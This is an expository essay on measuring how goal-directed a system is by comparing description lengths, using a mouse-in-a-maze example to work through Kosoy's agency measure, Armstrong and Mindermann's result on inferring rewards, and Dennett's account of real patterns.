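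The agent code counts the bits needed to describe everything except the planner. Orseau and colleagues note that with a simplicity prior over all programs, the device description exceeds the agent description by at most the length of an interpreter for agents. This is another form of the cap on savings under a simplicity baseline. They suggest the speed prior, which also penalizes computing time. But if devices are penalized for computation and agents are not penalized for planning, nearly everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they give a goal of length ℓ the prior 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), so that each bit of the goal's description counts twice. The code remains valid, but a bit in the goal's description is no longer equivalent to a bit in the rest of the message.

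### The odds that a random reward produced the policy

Xu and Rivera don't use a list of goals. They ask how much more likely a policy is if someone draws a reward function at random and finds an optimal policy for it than if someone picks every action at random:

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random actions).

The base-2 logarithm of G is the number of bits saved by a code based on random rewards. The message doesn't include a reward, because the code adds up the probabilities from all rewards that make π optimal. If ties between optimal policies are broken evenly, G equals the average of 1/ξ(T) over random rewards, counting zero for any reward that π doesn't maximise. G is therefore close to Kosoy's variant ADAM″, which also averages 1/ξ(T) but gives more weight to simple goals and includes goals that the policy pursues imperfectly. Xu and Rivera cover imperfect policies by also sampling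 nearly optimal ones.

They use sparsity in place of a simplicity prior, comparing rewards on a few transitions between states with rewards on all of them. Sparsity differs from simplicity. "Count the cheese" is short to state but not sparse, since it rewards 20 of the maze's 40 possible turns. A reward for one arbitrary transition among a million is as sparse as possible, but takes 20 bits to state. In their appendix, they describe Kosoy's measure as roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes the policy well. This description omits that Kosoy subtracts the utility function's complexity, so a simpler function raises the score. They also call the device mixture used by Orseau and colleagues more elegant than their own uniform sampling.

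Calculating G directly would mean checking every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which process produced a policy. If it gives a probability p to random rewards, then p/(1 − p) is an estimate of G. They tried this in three settings in 2024:

- They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put, which optimal policies did less. The classifier could not reliably separate sparse rewards from dense ones. In worlds with less structure, 10,000 random rewards produced almost 10,000 different optimal policies, so knowing that a policy is optimal for some random reward would save almost no bits there.
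- In a simulated taxi game, they trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and the classifiers learned to separate them. The researchers then altered 70 to 80 actions in policies trained on the normal game so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated these broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera report this as a failed test and describe their tests of generalisation in this game as inconclusive.
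- They fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, using either every token (a word or part of a word) as the training signal or only one or ten random tokens. A classifier that read the model's internal activations put models trained on a different set of problems in the right order of sparsity.

The language model result is evidence that sparse training leaves a detectable trace. Nobody measured code lengths for the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show whether a goal would shorten the description of what the model does.

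### Short descriptions of the world

In all these scores, an observer shortens the description of a system's behaviour. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, instead describes an agent as shortening the description of the world. For any utility function U on a finite set of world states x, define the probabilities

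P(x) ∝ 2^(αU(x)),

where α is any positive number. The codeword for x then has length −αU(x) plus a constant, so raising expected utility is the same as lowering the expected length of the world's description. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* gives the example of building a house. In a code that gives short codewords to worlds with a house, a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

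For the mouse, with α = 1 and one unit of utility per piece of cheese, a piece found takes 0.58 bits to describe and a piece missed takes 1.58. The maze takes 13.70 bits to describe after our mouse has finished and 11.70 after a perfect mouse has. With α = 2 these totals become 10.44 and 6.44, although the mice and their goal have not changed, so the number of bits measures success on an arbitrary scale. If utility has no upper limit, the probabilities may not add up to a finite number, and Wentworth then counts bits relative to a reference state.

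The equivalence holds for every utility function, including a degenerate one, so it doesn't show whether a goal explains a policy. In an example from a commenter called localdeity, a world has 2^100 states and the agent dislikes a random quarter of them. Reaching a state it likes narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, so complete success barely shortens the description. The commenter objected that the title's claim is true only in a degenerate sense for such goals. The goal code penalizes these goals for a different reason, their long descriptions. Listing the disliked states would take about 10^30 bits, so naming the goal could save bits only if the policy would take more than that to describe without it.

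A similar-sounding idea, much closer to the goal code, is that a goal can describe a system's actions more briefly than a table can. The table grows with the environment, but a short program that reads a map and puts a reward at the exit works for mazes of any size. "It wants to get out" then describes what the system does in all of them, as long as the decoder has the maps and a method for finding good policies. The goal shortens the description of the policies, regardless of what happens to the world.

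This idea also needs a rival description, because a short description alone doesn't imply a goal. "Always turn left" is short in every maze too. The measured savings also depend on whether we count the computation used in training. Suppose a 50,000-byte program trains a billion-byte chess network, and checking for checkmate takes 100 bytes. The network's plain Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the training program can reproduce it. If we also count the training computation, the goal saves much more.

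### Work that counts something other than code length

Some formal accounts of agency rely on optimality instead of comparing descriptions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test for whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them. The test doesn't penalize complicated interpretations, and the paper explicitly proposes it as an alternative to comparing predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a related framework in which an observer attributes states that combine beliefs and desires. This framework is also based on optimality, but it can represent some forms of limited thinking.

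In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts count bits without naming a goal. One of their five measures is the mutual information between a system's next action and its earlier ones, the average number of bits that knowing the earlier actions saves in coding the next one. A system running in circles can score well on this measure. They say that none of the five features they measure is enough by itself to identify intentional action.

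*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), co-written by MEG co-author Tom Everitt, scores models by performance instead of bits. It compares what a model achieves on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means performance no better than random, and a negative score means worse than random. In the tests, the model has to measure and stack blocks in Blocksworld. A model that measures badly will build a poor tower but can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

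MEG and the goal code don't separate inability from lack of effort in this way. Assuming the score is linear between its fixed points, our mouse gets 0.8 if it could have found all the cheese, and 1 if it could have found at most 18 pieces. The cheese-avoider gets −0.8 if it could have found all the cheese. But the task supplies the goal, so the method can't be used to discover a system's goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the 2025 measure differs from plain performance and carries over between tasks. It also reviews when an observer can identify an unknown goal from behaviour. This is possible in principle if the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer sees everything and can design those environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold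 for agents built on language models.

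## Whether the shortest code picks out one goal

The 20 turns of the mouse that finds 18 of the 20 pieces of cheese can be explained in two ways. The mouse may be careless, wanting all the cheese but taking two wrong turns. Or it may be picky, wanting the cheese at 18 junctions, preferring the empty side at the other two, and getting everything it wanted. By the reasoning in *Finding Goals in the World Model*, the careless mouse should have the shorter description, but in the maze the difference is very small.

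### Two places to write the exceptions

For the careless mouse, the utility function is "count the cheese" and the index records the misses. The index picks one policy out of 211, which takes log₂ 211 = 7.72 bits. For the picky mouse, the utility function specifies the two junctions. There are 190 possible pairs, so specifying one takes log₂ 190 = 7.57 bits. The index takes no bits because only one policy gets the top score. Encoding the misses therefore takes almost the same number of bits in the index as in the utility function.

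The rest of the difference is overhead. The codebook needs one more bit after the name of each listed goal to mark whether a list of exceptions follows, so "Count the cheese" takes 7 bits for either mouse. The picky mouse's list must also start with its length, a number from 1 to 20, which takes 4.32 bits. The cut-off takes 3.01 bits for both mice, because both utility functions count desired turns out of 20 and so have the same number of policies at each score. In total, the careless mouse's code takes 17.73 bits and the picky mouse's takes 21.90.

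The lead of 4.17 bits hardly grows as the maze gets longer. If the mouse always misses one piece in ten, the figures are:

| Junctions | Misses | Bits for the misses in the index | Bits for the misses in the goal | Bits for the list's length | Careless mouse's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 7.72 | 7.57 | 4.32 | 4.17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 464.59 | 464.42 | 9.97 | 9.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 468,986.2 | 468,986.0 | 19.93 | 19.76 |

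The number of bits needed to encode the misses grows in proportion to the number of junctions, n, while the lead grows like log₂ n. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) gives the same logarithmic rate for two-part codes in general, in which recording lengths and boundaries can add O(log n) bits for an object of length n.

A better code for the exceptions removes even this growth. The cut-off and index for "count the cheese" already identify the mouse's exact policy in 3.01 + 7.72 = 10.73 bits. The picky mouse's utility function can contain those same bits and give 1 to the policy they identify and 0 to every other. This function has only two scores, so its cut-off takes 1 bit. The total is 7 + 10.73 + 1 = 18.73 bits, one more than for the careless mouse, and the gap stays at one bit for a maze of any length. If each bit halves a goal's probability, the careless mouse is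 only twice as likely as the picky one.

Kosoy's formula gives a larger gap of 3.01 bits, entirely because it leaves out the careless mouse's cut-off but counts the same bits when they are part of the picky mouse's utility function. With 1,000 junctions, this omission raises the odds to roughly 300 to 1.

### Why the degenerate function ties

The same manoeuvre works for every policy and every goal. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi analyse it for an arbitrary binary string x, using a function that Kolmogorov proposed in 1974:

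h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

This structure function gives the length of the shortest index for x when the model S takes at most α bits to describe. Increasing α never lengthens the index. But a model and an index together form a program for x, so their total length is at least K(x) minus a constant. The set {x} reaches this limit to within a constant, since it takes K(x) bits plus a constant to describe and needs no index.

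Under a uniform baseline, a policy is a string of this kind and its high-scoring set is the model. Let K(π) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints π when given the map. The degenerate utility function of π then takes K(π) bits plus a constant to state. No goal code can be more than a constant shorter, because a fixed decoder can print π from any goal code. So the degenerate function ties with the best utility function, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

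No tie appeared in the original codebook because it could encode a degenerate function only as a table of 20 turns, which takes 20 bits even though the policy has a shorter description. A general programming language has no such restriction, so the degenerate function can use the policy's shortest description, even if that description begins by counting cheese.

The careless mouse and the fully picky one are the two ends of a long series of near-ties. Suppose a utility function specifies the mouse's exact turns at the first 500 of the maze's 1,000 junctions and counts cheese at the rest. If the mouse missed 50 pieces in each half, the function needs about 230 bits for the misses in the first half, and the index needs about 231 for those in the second. With overheads, the code is only about 14 bits longer than the careless mouse's code of 480. Moving the boundary to any other junction hardly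 changes the total, but the number of bits that we call "the goal" ranges from 7 to more than 470.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, at any given level of model complexity, the number of sets that tie for the shortest index is at most polynomial in the length of the string. But this limit applies to sets of policies, and many different utility functions can have the same high-scoring set.

Commenters on PreDCA feared that an overfitted utility function would win by an unlimited margin, which is worse than a tie. Suppose an agent chooses among N actions at each step and the baseline is uniform. They argued that adding one of the agent's actions to the utility function lengthens its program by one symbol, or 1 bit, and divides the probability of the high-scoring set by N. With more than two actions, the function would gain on every step.

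The argument undercounts the bits needed to encode each symbol. A symbol that names one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, which is exactly what it adds to g. With four actions and 1,000 steps, the argument counts one bit per symbol instead of two, so it gives the overfitted function a score of 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. For a patternless policy, the actual score is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits, minus a constant for the rest of the program.

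The commenters were right about a related case. If the actions come from a brain whose description is much shorter than the full list of actions, "acts exactly like this brain" does score very high under a uniform baseline, because the behaviour has a pattern. But any other utility function that captures the whole pattern gets the same score up to a constant, so this one still doesn't score clearly higher than the rest.

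### Choosing the simplest of the near-shortest

Statisticians who work with Kolmogorov complexity break such ties with a standard rule, which is to take the model with the shortest description among those whose total code length is close to the minimum. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call any model that reaches the minimum, up to a constant, a sufficient statistic, and the simplest of these the minimal sufficient statistic. Simpler models leave out some of the regularity in the data, and each extra bit in a more complex one only moves a bit of noise from the index to the model.

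For the mouse, the rule gives "count the cheese", whose utility function takes 7 bits, against 17.73 for the picky version in the small maze and about 480 in the maze of 1,000 junctions. This matches the common-sense view that the misses are mistakes. The rule gets this result by adding a second criterion to code length, because the two mice differ by one bit on length alone.

The rule has some justification beyond tidiness. The randomness deficiency of x, log₂|S| − K(x | S), measures how far x is from being a typical member of S. When it is near zero, x has no simple property that sets it apart from most of the set. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, at any level of complexity, the model with the shortest two-part code has the lowest deficiency to within a logarithmic term. So if "count the cheese" gives a near-shortest code, the mouse is a typical example of a mouse that finds at least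 18 pieces, and its misses follow no pattern that a longer goal could use to shorten the code.

Data can be typical of a model even if the cause the model suggests didn't produce them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of a fair coin that lands the same way 100,000 times. A method that named a fair coin as the source would be correct, but they say it would surely be a bad method. Similarly, an animal built to find cheese might by bad luck behave as though it were avoiding cheese, and a good method of ascribing goals would then ascribe the wrong goal.

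Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, is the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines it as the smallest K(S) among the sets S in which x is a random element, to within c bits. Applied to policies, sophistication would measure how complex a policy's goal is, not how well the policy pursues it. For example, a mouse that pursues cheese perfectly and one that makes careless mistakes can both have the sophistication of the goal "count the cheese".

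The choice of discrepancy, meaning how many bits longer than the shortest code a code can be and still count as near-shortest, matters for short policies. In the small maze, the constant utility function gives a code of 21 bits, 3.27 more than the careless mouse's. With a discrepancy of 4 bits, the simplest candidate is therefore the constant function, and the mouse has no goal. With 1,000 junctions, the constant function's code is 521 bits longer, so any reasonable discrepancy gives the same answer. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) looks for a definition without this parameter and finds the task difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a two-part description includes the length of each part as well as its contents, so a fair comparison has to allow for these extra bits.

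The tie-break also requires a uniform baseline. *Meaningful Information* shows that the division into meaningful and accidental information becomes trivial if the class of models contains a universal one, which can imitate all the others. All the information can then go into the second part of the code. With a simplicity baseline, the constant utility function plays this role. It takes a few bits to state, and the index then describes π in about K(π) bits, so the total is within a constant of the minimum for every policy. Choosing the simplest of the near-shortest codes would therefore always lead to the conclusion that the system has no goal. A preference for simple goals helps only with the uniform baseline, where the function that ties for first place is the degenerate one.

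Nobody can carry out the procedure in full, because K is not computable. A program can, however, run all possible programs in parallel and keep the shortest two-part code found so far. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that this search eventually settles on a best model, but we can never be sure that it has. They also prove that no program can approximate the lowest achievable deficiency from above or from below, so we can't know how well the model fits even as the search improves it.

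Claims that a policy has a complex goal are also hard to prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that strings of high sophistication exist, but that we can't identify a specific one because of Gregory Chaitin's theorem on the limits of proof. We can therefore prove an upper limit on the length of a system's goal by writing the goal down, but we can't prove that it must be longer than some modest number of bits. Many objects that look richly structured also have low sophistication, because the measure allows unlimited computing time.

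The simplest adequate model can also have strange content. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) reports that several versions of sophistication, based on sets or on probability distributions, agree to within O(log |x|) bits, so the amount of structure doesn't depend much on the type of model. But it notes that a set and an index can contain different computational information from x, even when each is easy to obtain from the other. Such a set may share much information with the halting problem, the question of which programs ever stop. The simplest adequate utility function for an unusual policy might not be recognisable as a goal.

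### Any set of policies can be a goal

These results about sets apply directly to utility functions because the two are almost interchangeable. For any finite set S of policies, let U_S be the indicator function that gives 1 to each policy in S and 0 to every other. The policies that score at least as well as a given member of S are then exactly the members of S. So S is the high-scoring set of U_S, and stating U_S takes only a constant number of bits more than describing S. Conversely, a utility function and a cut-off determine a set.

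A goal code that allows any utility function on policies is therefore just an ordinary two-part code. It finds regularities but does not distinguish goals from other regularities. For a mouse that turns left at every odd-numbered junction and unpredictably elsewhere, the best "goal" is to turn left at odd-numbered junctions, and calling this a utility function adds nothing to the description.

We could require utility functions to depend on outcomes instead of policies. How much this excludes depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome is the total amount of cheese found, no utility function can distinguish between the 190 policies that find 18 pieces, so the index takes at least 7.57 bits and the picky mouse's goal can't be expressed. But if the outcome lists which pieces the mouse found, each policy has its own outcome, and a utility function can again pick out any set of policies.

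Chance also limits which goals an observer can ascribe. Suppose a mouse chooses among three levers. The first always delivers cheese, the second never does, and the third does so with probability 1/2. For any utility function on outcomes, the expected utility of the third lever is the average of the other two, so at least one of them scores as well as it does. The set of levers that score at least as high as the third therefore has two or more members, and g is at most log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. For the first lever, g can be log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The third lever has no degenerate function, so an observer who defines utility on outcomes can't ascribe to the mouse the goal of pressing that lever for its own sake.

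This makes utility over outcomes closer to the everyday notion of a goal, since saying that something acts in order to perform those same actions is rarely a satisfying explanation. But the list of outcomes doesn't come from the data. An observer who counts total cheese and one who tracks individual pieces can reach different conclusions about the same mouse, and we can't use code length to choose between them unless we also count the bits that describe each observer's list.

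### Equivalent goals and different machines

Some ties are harmless. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change how it ranks policies, so the high-scoring sets stay the same and the code lengths differ only by the bits needed to state the change. Armstrong and Mindermann call this representational unidentifiability and see no problem in it, because the preferences are the same.

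Applying a curved transformation to the utility of outcomes can change an agent's preferences over gambles. A mouse that values n pieces of cheese at n is indifferent between one piece for certain and a coin toss between none and two. If it values them at n², it prefers the coin toss, and if it values them at √n, it prefers the certain piece. The maze involves no chance, so all three utility functions rank the policies identically and have the same g. The shortest code uses whichever function is shortest to state, presumably n. That is a reasonable default, but the mouse's turns provide no evidence for it over the other two. We would need to offer the mouse gambles to find out which function fits.

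The choice of universal machine matters more. If switching machines changes K(U) by at most c bits for each goal, it can change the difference between two goals by up to 2c bits, so only a lead of more than 2c bits is sure to survive the switch. The lead of "count the cheese" over the constant function grows by about half a bit per junction, so in a long enough maze it exceeds any fixed 2c. But the careless mouse's lead over the picky one stays at one bit, so for a maze of any length there are machines on which the picky mouse has the shorter code. Observing more behaviour of the same kind can therefore show that the turns are related to cheese, but not that the misses are mistakes.

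The way we write down the policy also matters, but some changes have little effect. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the structure function barely changes under any computable one-to-one relabelling of all strings. For instance, numbering the junctions in a different order makes little difference if the new order is simple to describe. Replacing a policy with its shortest program, however, destroys the structure, because that program is an incompressible string and its simplest adequate model is the set of all strings of the same length. Goal ascription must therefore start from the system's behaviour rather than a compressed encoding of it.

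Beliefs add another dependence. A policy that is optimal for one goal under one prior may be optimal for another goal under a different prior. For the case where the observer already knows the agent's prior, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines a "semidescriptive" measure of agency,

g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where the minimum again runs over policies that do at least as well as π. Kosoy notes that g₀ keeps its invariance, up to a constant, if we change the machine that measures K but leave the prior alone. If we let the prior change with the machine, the invariance fails. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* traces the corresponding failure for AIXI to a lack of exploration. An agent that never tests its initial bias keeps it for ever, so a different starting machine can mean permanently different behaviour.

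### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy uses g₀ to ask whether behaviour determines a goal. The candidates for π's utility function are those that reach the supremum or come close to it. She expects no stable answer for an arbitrary system, and remarks that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. But she hopes that the answer becomes stable as g₀ grows. The degenerate function is then no longer a candidate, because its score, like that of the wrapped reward function, is at most about zero.

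To simplify the problem, she considers the extreme case in which g₀ is infinite and π is the AIXI policy for some computable utility function. Even then she doesn't expect complete uniqueness, because a small change to rewards that occur only a limited number of times may not affect the best policy. Her conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that if π is AIXI for both U₁ and U₂, then the two are locally equivalent. This means that around every infinite history there is a neighbourhood, made up of all histories that share some finite opening with it, in which

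U₁ = αU₂ + β

for some number β and some positive number α. These numbers may differ from one neighbourhood to another.

The conjecture is false as Kosoy first stated it. In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Frank_R asked whether one could change a utility function far away from the optimal policy without changing which policy is optimal. Kosoy agreed and gave a counterexample in which U₂ equals U₁ except after some action that π never takes, where U₂ is always 0. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, this change cannot make that action more attractive, so π remains optimal. But U₁ may still rank some histories after that action above others, which U₂ does not.

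The heater controller has the same ambiguity. Its optimal policies always heat in the morning. If we give the lowest possible score to every day that starts without heating, the same sixteen policies stay optimal. After an unheated morning, the original utility function scores a warm evening higher than a cold one and the altered function scores them equally, but we can't infer this difference from any optimal policy.

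Kosoy suggested several repairs in her reply to Frank_R. Utility could depend only on observations, not actions. Rewards could be instrumental, which roughly means that they depend on what the environment still makes possible. The conclusion could cover only histories that π can produce, though she thought this might be too weak for her purposes. Or π could be required to act optimally even after actions it would never take, but she didn't know how to extend that condition to agents with a finite score.

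Another commenter found a problem with using observations alone. Suppose the agent observes either "green" or "red" at each step, and let k be the number of greens before the first red. Let U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k), with both equal to 1 if red never comes. The agent's prior puts probability 3/4 on a world where each button, green or red, produces its own color. After n greens, the expected shortfall from 1 under U₁ is at most (5/8) × 2^(−n) for pressing green and at least (6/8) × 2^(−n) for pressing red. Under U₂, the corresponding bounds are (1/2) × 3^(−n) and (3/4) × 3^(−n). So "always press green" is optimal for both utility functions.

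Yet the two functions are not locally equivalent. Both equal 1 at the history in which every observation is green, so α and β would have to add up to 1 near that history. A history with n greens followed by a red then requires α = (3/2)^n, and no single α can satisfy this for every large n.

This example refutes the repaired conjecture as stated, but not as intended. "Always press green" is a very simple policy, so its g₀ is small instead of infinite. The commenter suspected that the same problem arises for policies with an infinite score but found it hard to construct an example. It is still unknown whether any natural version of the conjecture is true.

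A proof would still leave a practical gap. In Kosoy's alignment proposal, the AI has to pursue the inferred utility function better than the person does, which she calls superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the inference presumably becomes exact only as the score tends to infinity, and in that limit the policy is already optimal, so the AI can't improve on it. For a person with a finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy therefore gives the AI another advantage, such as faster hardware.

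### What the decoder assumes

So far, the rule for getting from a goal to behaviour has been fixed. The decoder lists the policies that score at least as well as the cut-off and uses the index to choose one. Armstrong and Mindermann let this rule vary. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

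Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π. Observing more behaviour can't help, since the problem remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever an AI does without knowing which reward function is correct, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

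One might expect simplicity to narrow the field, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it doesn't. They exhibit three degenerate pairs:

- the planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the degenerate reward function for π;
- the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

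A short program can build each of these from π, and another can compute π from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which a few basic operations on planners and rewards have short programs. By the same reasoning, if (p, R) is compatible with π, then the pair with both signs reversed is also compatible and has nearly the same complexity. Describing a person as pursuing R fairly well is therefore about as simple as describing them as pursuing the opposite of R fairly badly.

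Part of this result does not apply to the goal code, because its decoder is fixed before anyone sees the policy. π can't be built into the planner, so the pair with zero reward is unavailable. The decoder also counts only high-scoring policies, which rules out the anti-greedy planner and the reversed pairs. The greedy planner with a reward for doing what π does is still possible. This pair corresponds to the degenerate utility function, and preferring the simplest near-shortest code excludes it. That preference also requires a fixed decoder, because if the planner could vary, the simplest reward would always be 0 and the planner would contain everything else.

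Compression gives no reason to count only high-scoring policies. Suppose we add to each message one bit that tells the decoder whether to list the policies that score at least as well as the mouse or those that score at most as well. Then "the mouse seeks cheese" and "the mouse tries to minimise cheese but does the reverse of what it wants" have codes of equal length, and the mouse's turns can't break the tie in any maze. The rule of counting only high scorers is therefore a "normative assumption", Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about the planner or the reward that observation can't establish.

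Whether that is an objection depends on what the goal is used for. If it is only meant to describe behaviour, the rule is close to a definition. We call cheese the mouse's goal because the mouse's behaviour tends to get it cheese, and to say that the mouse wants to avoid cheese and always fails is to use "wants" in an unusual way. But if an AI acts on someone's behalf, the sign of the utility function decides whether it helps or harms them. The AI's designers then need to assume that people tend to promote what they value, which is very plausible but has to be justified by something other than the data or the length of a code.

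Kosoy's disagreement with Armstrong and Mindermann is also about whether an observer may assume a particular connection between an agent's goals and its actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reads them as arguing that behaviour alone can't determine a utility function, and argues that it can, at least for systems with a high measure of agency. Her measure assumes that an agent's policy does well in expected utility under its prior, which settles most of what Armstrong and Mindermann leave to the planner. Both mathematical claims can therefore be true.

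With a fixed decoder, the shortest code can treat a systematic mistake as part of the goal. Suppose all 100 of the mouse's misses in the long maze occur at junctions with red lighting, which the map marks, and that the mouse finds the cheese everywhere else. Encoding the misses in the index takes 464.59 bits, while adding "except under red light" to the goal might take 10. The shortest code then describes a mouse that doesn't want the cheese under red light, although the mouse may simply be unable to see it there. If we let the decoder include a planner that is blind under red light, the phrase takes about the same 10 bits in the planner as in the goal, so the two explanations tie again.

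People often make errors of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A goal code with a fixed decoder would count such a bias as part of what people want whenever stating it took fewer bits than leaving it to the index.

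The paper also argues that the pair most people would endorse for a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how large each bias is in every situation, and it depends on judgements that differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. The paper presents this as a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. One serious objection is that the shortest program for a person's policy might itself consist of the person's real planner applied to their real reward. The degenerate pairs would then implicitly contain the real pair and be no simpler. But even then the real pair would only tie with them in simplicity, and nothing in the program would mark which part is the reward. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can do equally well with no further fact to decide between them.

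## Dennett's real patterns and the reality of goals

Dennett holds that beliefs and goals are real, and also that there may be no fact about which of two interpretations is right. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains how both can be true. It compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, yet physicists take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost is just as well defined but has no use.

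Ascribing beliefs and goals to people helps us predict what they will do. If you throw a brick at someone, you can expect them to duck, because they will see the brick and won't want it to hit them. Predicting this from the light that reaches their eyes and the chemistry of their nerves would be hopeless. Expecting them to duck is an example of what Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we assume that a system has beliefs and goals and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. In the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics and the exact state of the system's parts, and in the design stance, we predict from how the parts are supposed to work.

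The intentional stance works only if there is some order in the behaviour to exploit. Dennett therefore asks when a pattern is real.

### Noisy bar codes

Dennett's test case is a set of six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, making five black bars, and added random noise, from 1% in the cleanest image to 33% and 50% in the two noisiest.

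Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this message the bit map. We can instead describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. If we allow 20 bits for the bars and 10 for the number of exceptions, this takes about 100 bits with 1% of the dots flipped, 848 with 33%, and 925 with 50%, which is more than the bit map. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it. The bars are therefore not a pattern in the image with 50% of its dots flipped, even though the same program produced it.

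A pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. People see the bars at a glance because human vision is good at detecting edges. If we wrote out the image with 10% noise as a string of digits, each standing for four dots, hardly anyone would suspect a pattern, but we could still use the bars to shorten its description.

Dennett adds in a footnote that a general system has to cover every possible image of 900 dots, so its longest names are as long as the bit map. This requirement rules out naming the six images A to F and sending a single letter instead of 900 bits. It also rules out a special codeword for one mouse's exact turns.

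We don't always want to reproduce the exceptions. We can describe the image as bars with every exception listed, as bars with 25% noise, or just as bars. For the mouse in the maze, the corresponding descriptions are the complete goal code, "it wants cheese and finds at least 18 pieces", and "it wants cheese".

### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett moves from dots to minds by way of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells that are on or off, and one rule determines each cell's state at the next tick. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and a cell with any other number turns off or stays off.

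Five cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which travels diagonally across the grid. Another arrangement, an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks. The individual cells don't move, but someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict a good deal without applying the rule cell by cell. One could in principle build a universal computer from such parts. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about 10^13 cells.

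Such a computer could play chess against itself. An observer who knew which configurations stood for which moves could predict White's next move by working out the best one, without calculating cells. The prediction might fail if the program played badly or stray debris broke the machine, but it would take almost no work. Dennett contrasts this shortcut with computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

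The goal saves the observer computation, much as in Kosoy's measure that penalizes running time. This differs from the saving in the noisy images because the Game of Life's starting configuration and deterministic rule already give a complete description of everything that will happen. The goal also predicts much less than they do, since the next chess move does not determine the state of most cells.

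Ascribing a goal to a player can reduce the number of bits needed to record the player's moves. Dennett remarks that a chess player using the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves. If the opponent's actual move were always among the remaining tenth, this would save log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per move, or 133 bits over 40 moves.

### From patterns to goals

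Applied to goal codes, Dennett's criterion gives a short argument:

1. A pattern in some data is real if it makes possible a description shorter than the bit map.
2. For some policies, naming a goal makes such a description possible.
3. Therefore, in those policies, the goal is a real pattern.

The second premise is the easiest to defend. The bit map of a policy is the table of actions that a uniform baseline encodes, and the earlier example of the mice in the mazes showed that a goal can give a shorter description than this table. The heater's threshold rule also gives a shorter description, but without mentioning a goal. The goal therefore describes a real pattern, but this doesn't settle whether it describes that pattern better than a rule does.

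The first premise allows for patterns that arise by luck. Our mouse saved 3.27 bits, and at most 10.4% of mice that chose their turns by tossing coins would save that much or more. By Dennett's criterion, the pattern in those mice's turns is real, even though cheese had no part in producing it. Conversely, the image with 50% noise has a cause but no pattern. Dennett's criterion doesn't require a larger saving, but someone who wants real patterns to have causes can require one, since ten more bits make a saving by luck about a thousand times less likely.

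In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher Tyler Millhouse accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern. But Dennett also treats a simple model of a complicated system as a compressed version of the system's detailed behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the practice of data science undermines this step.

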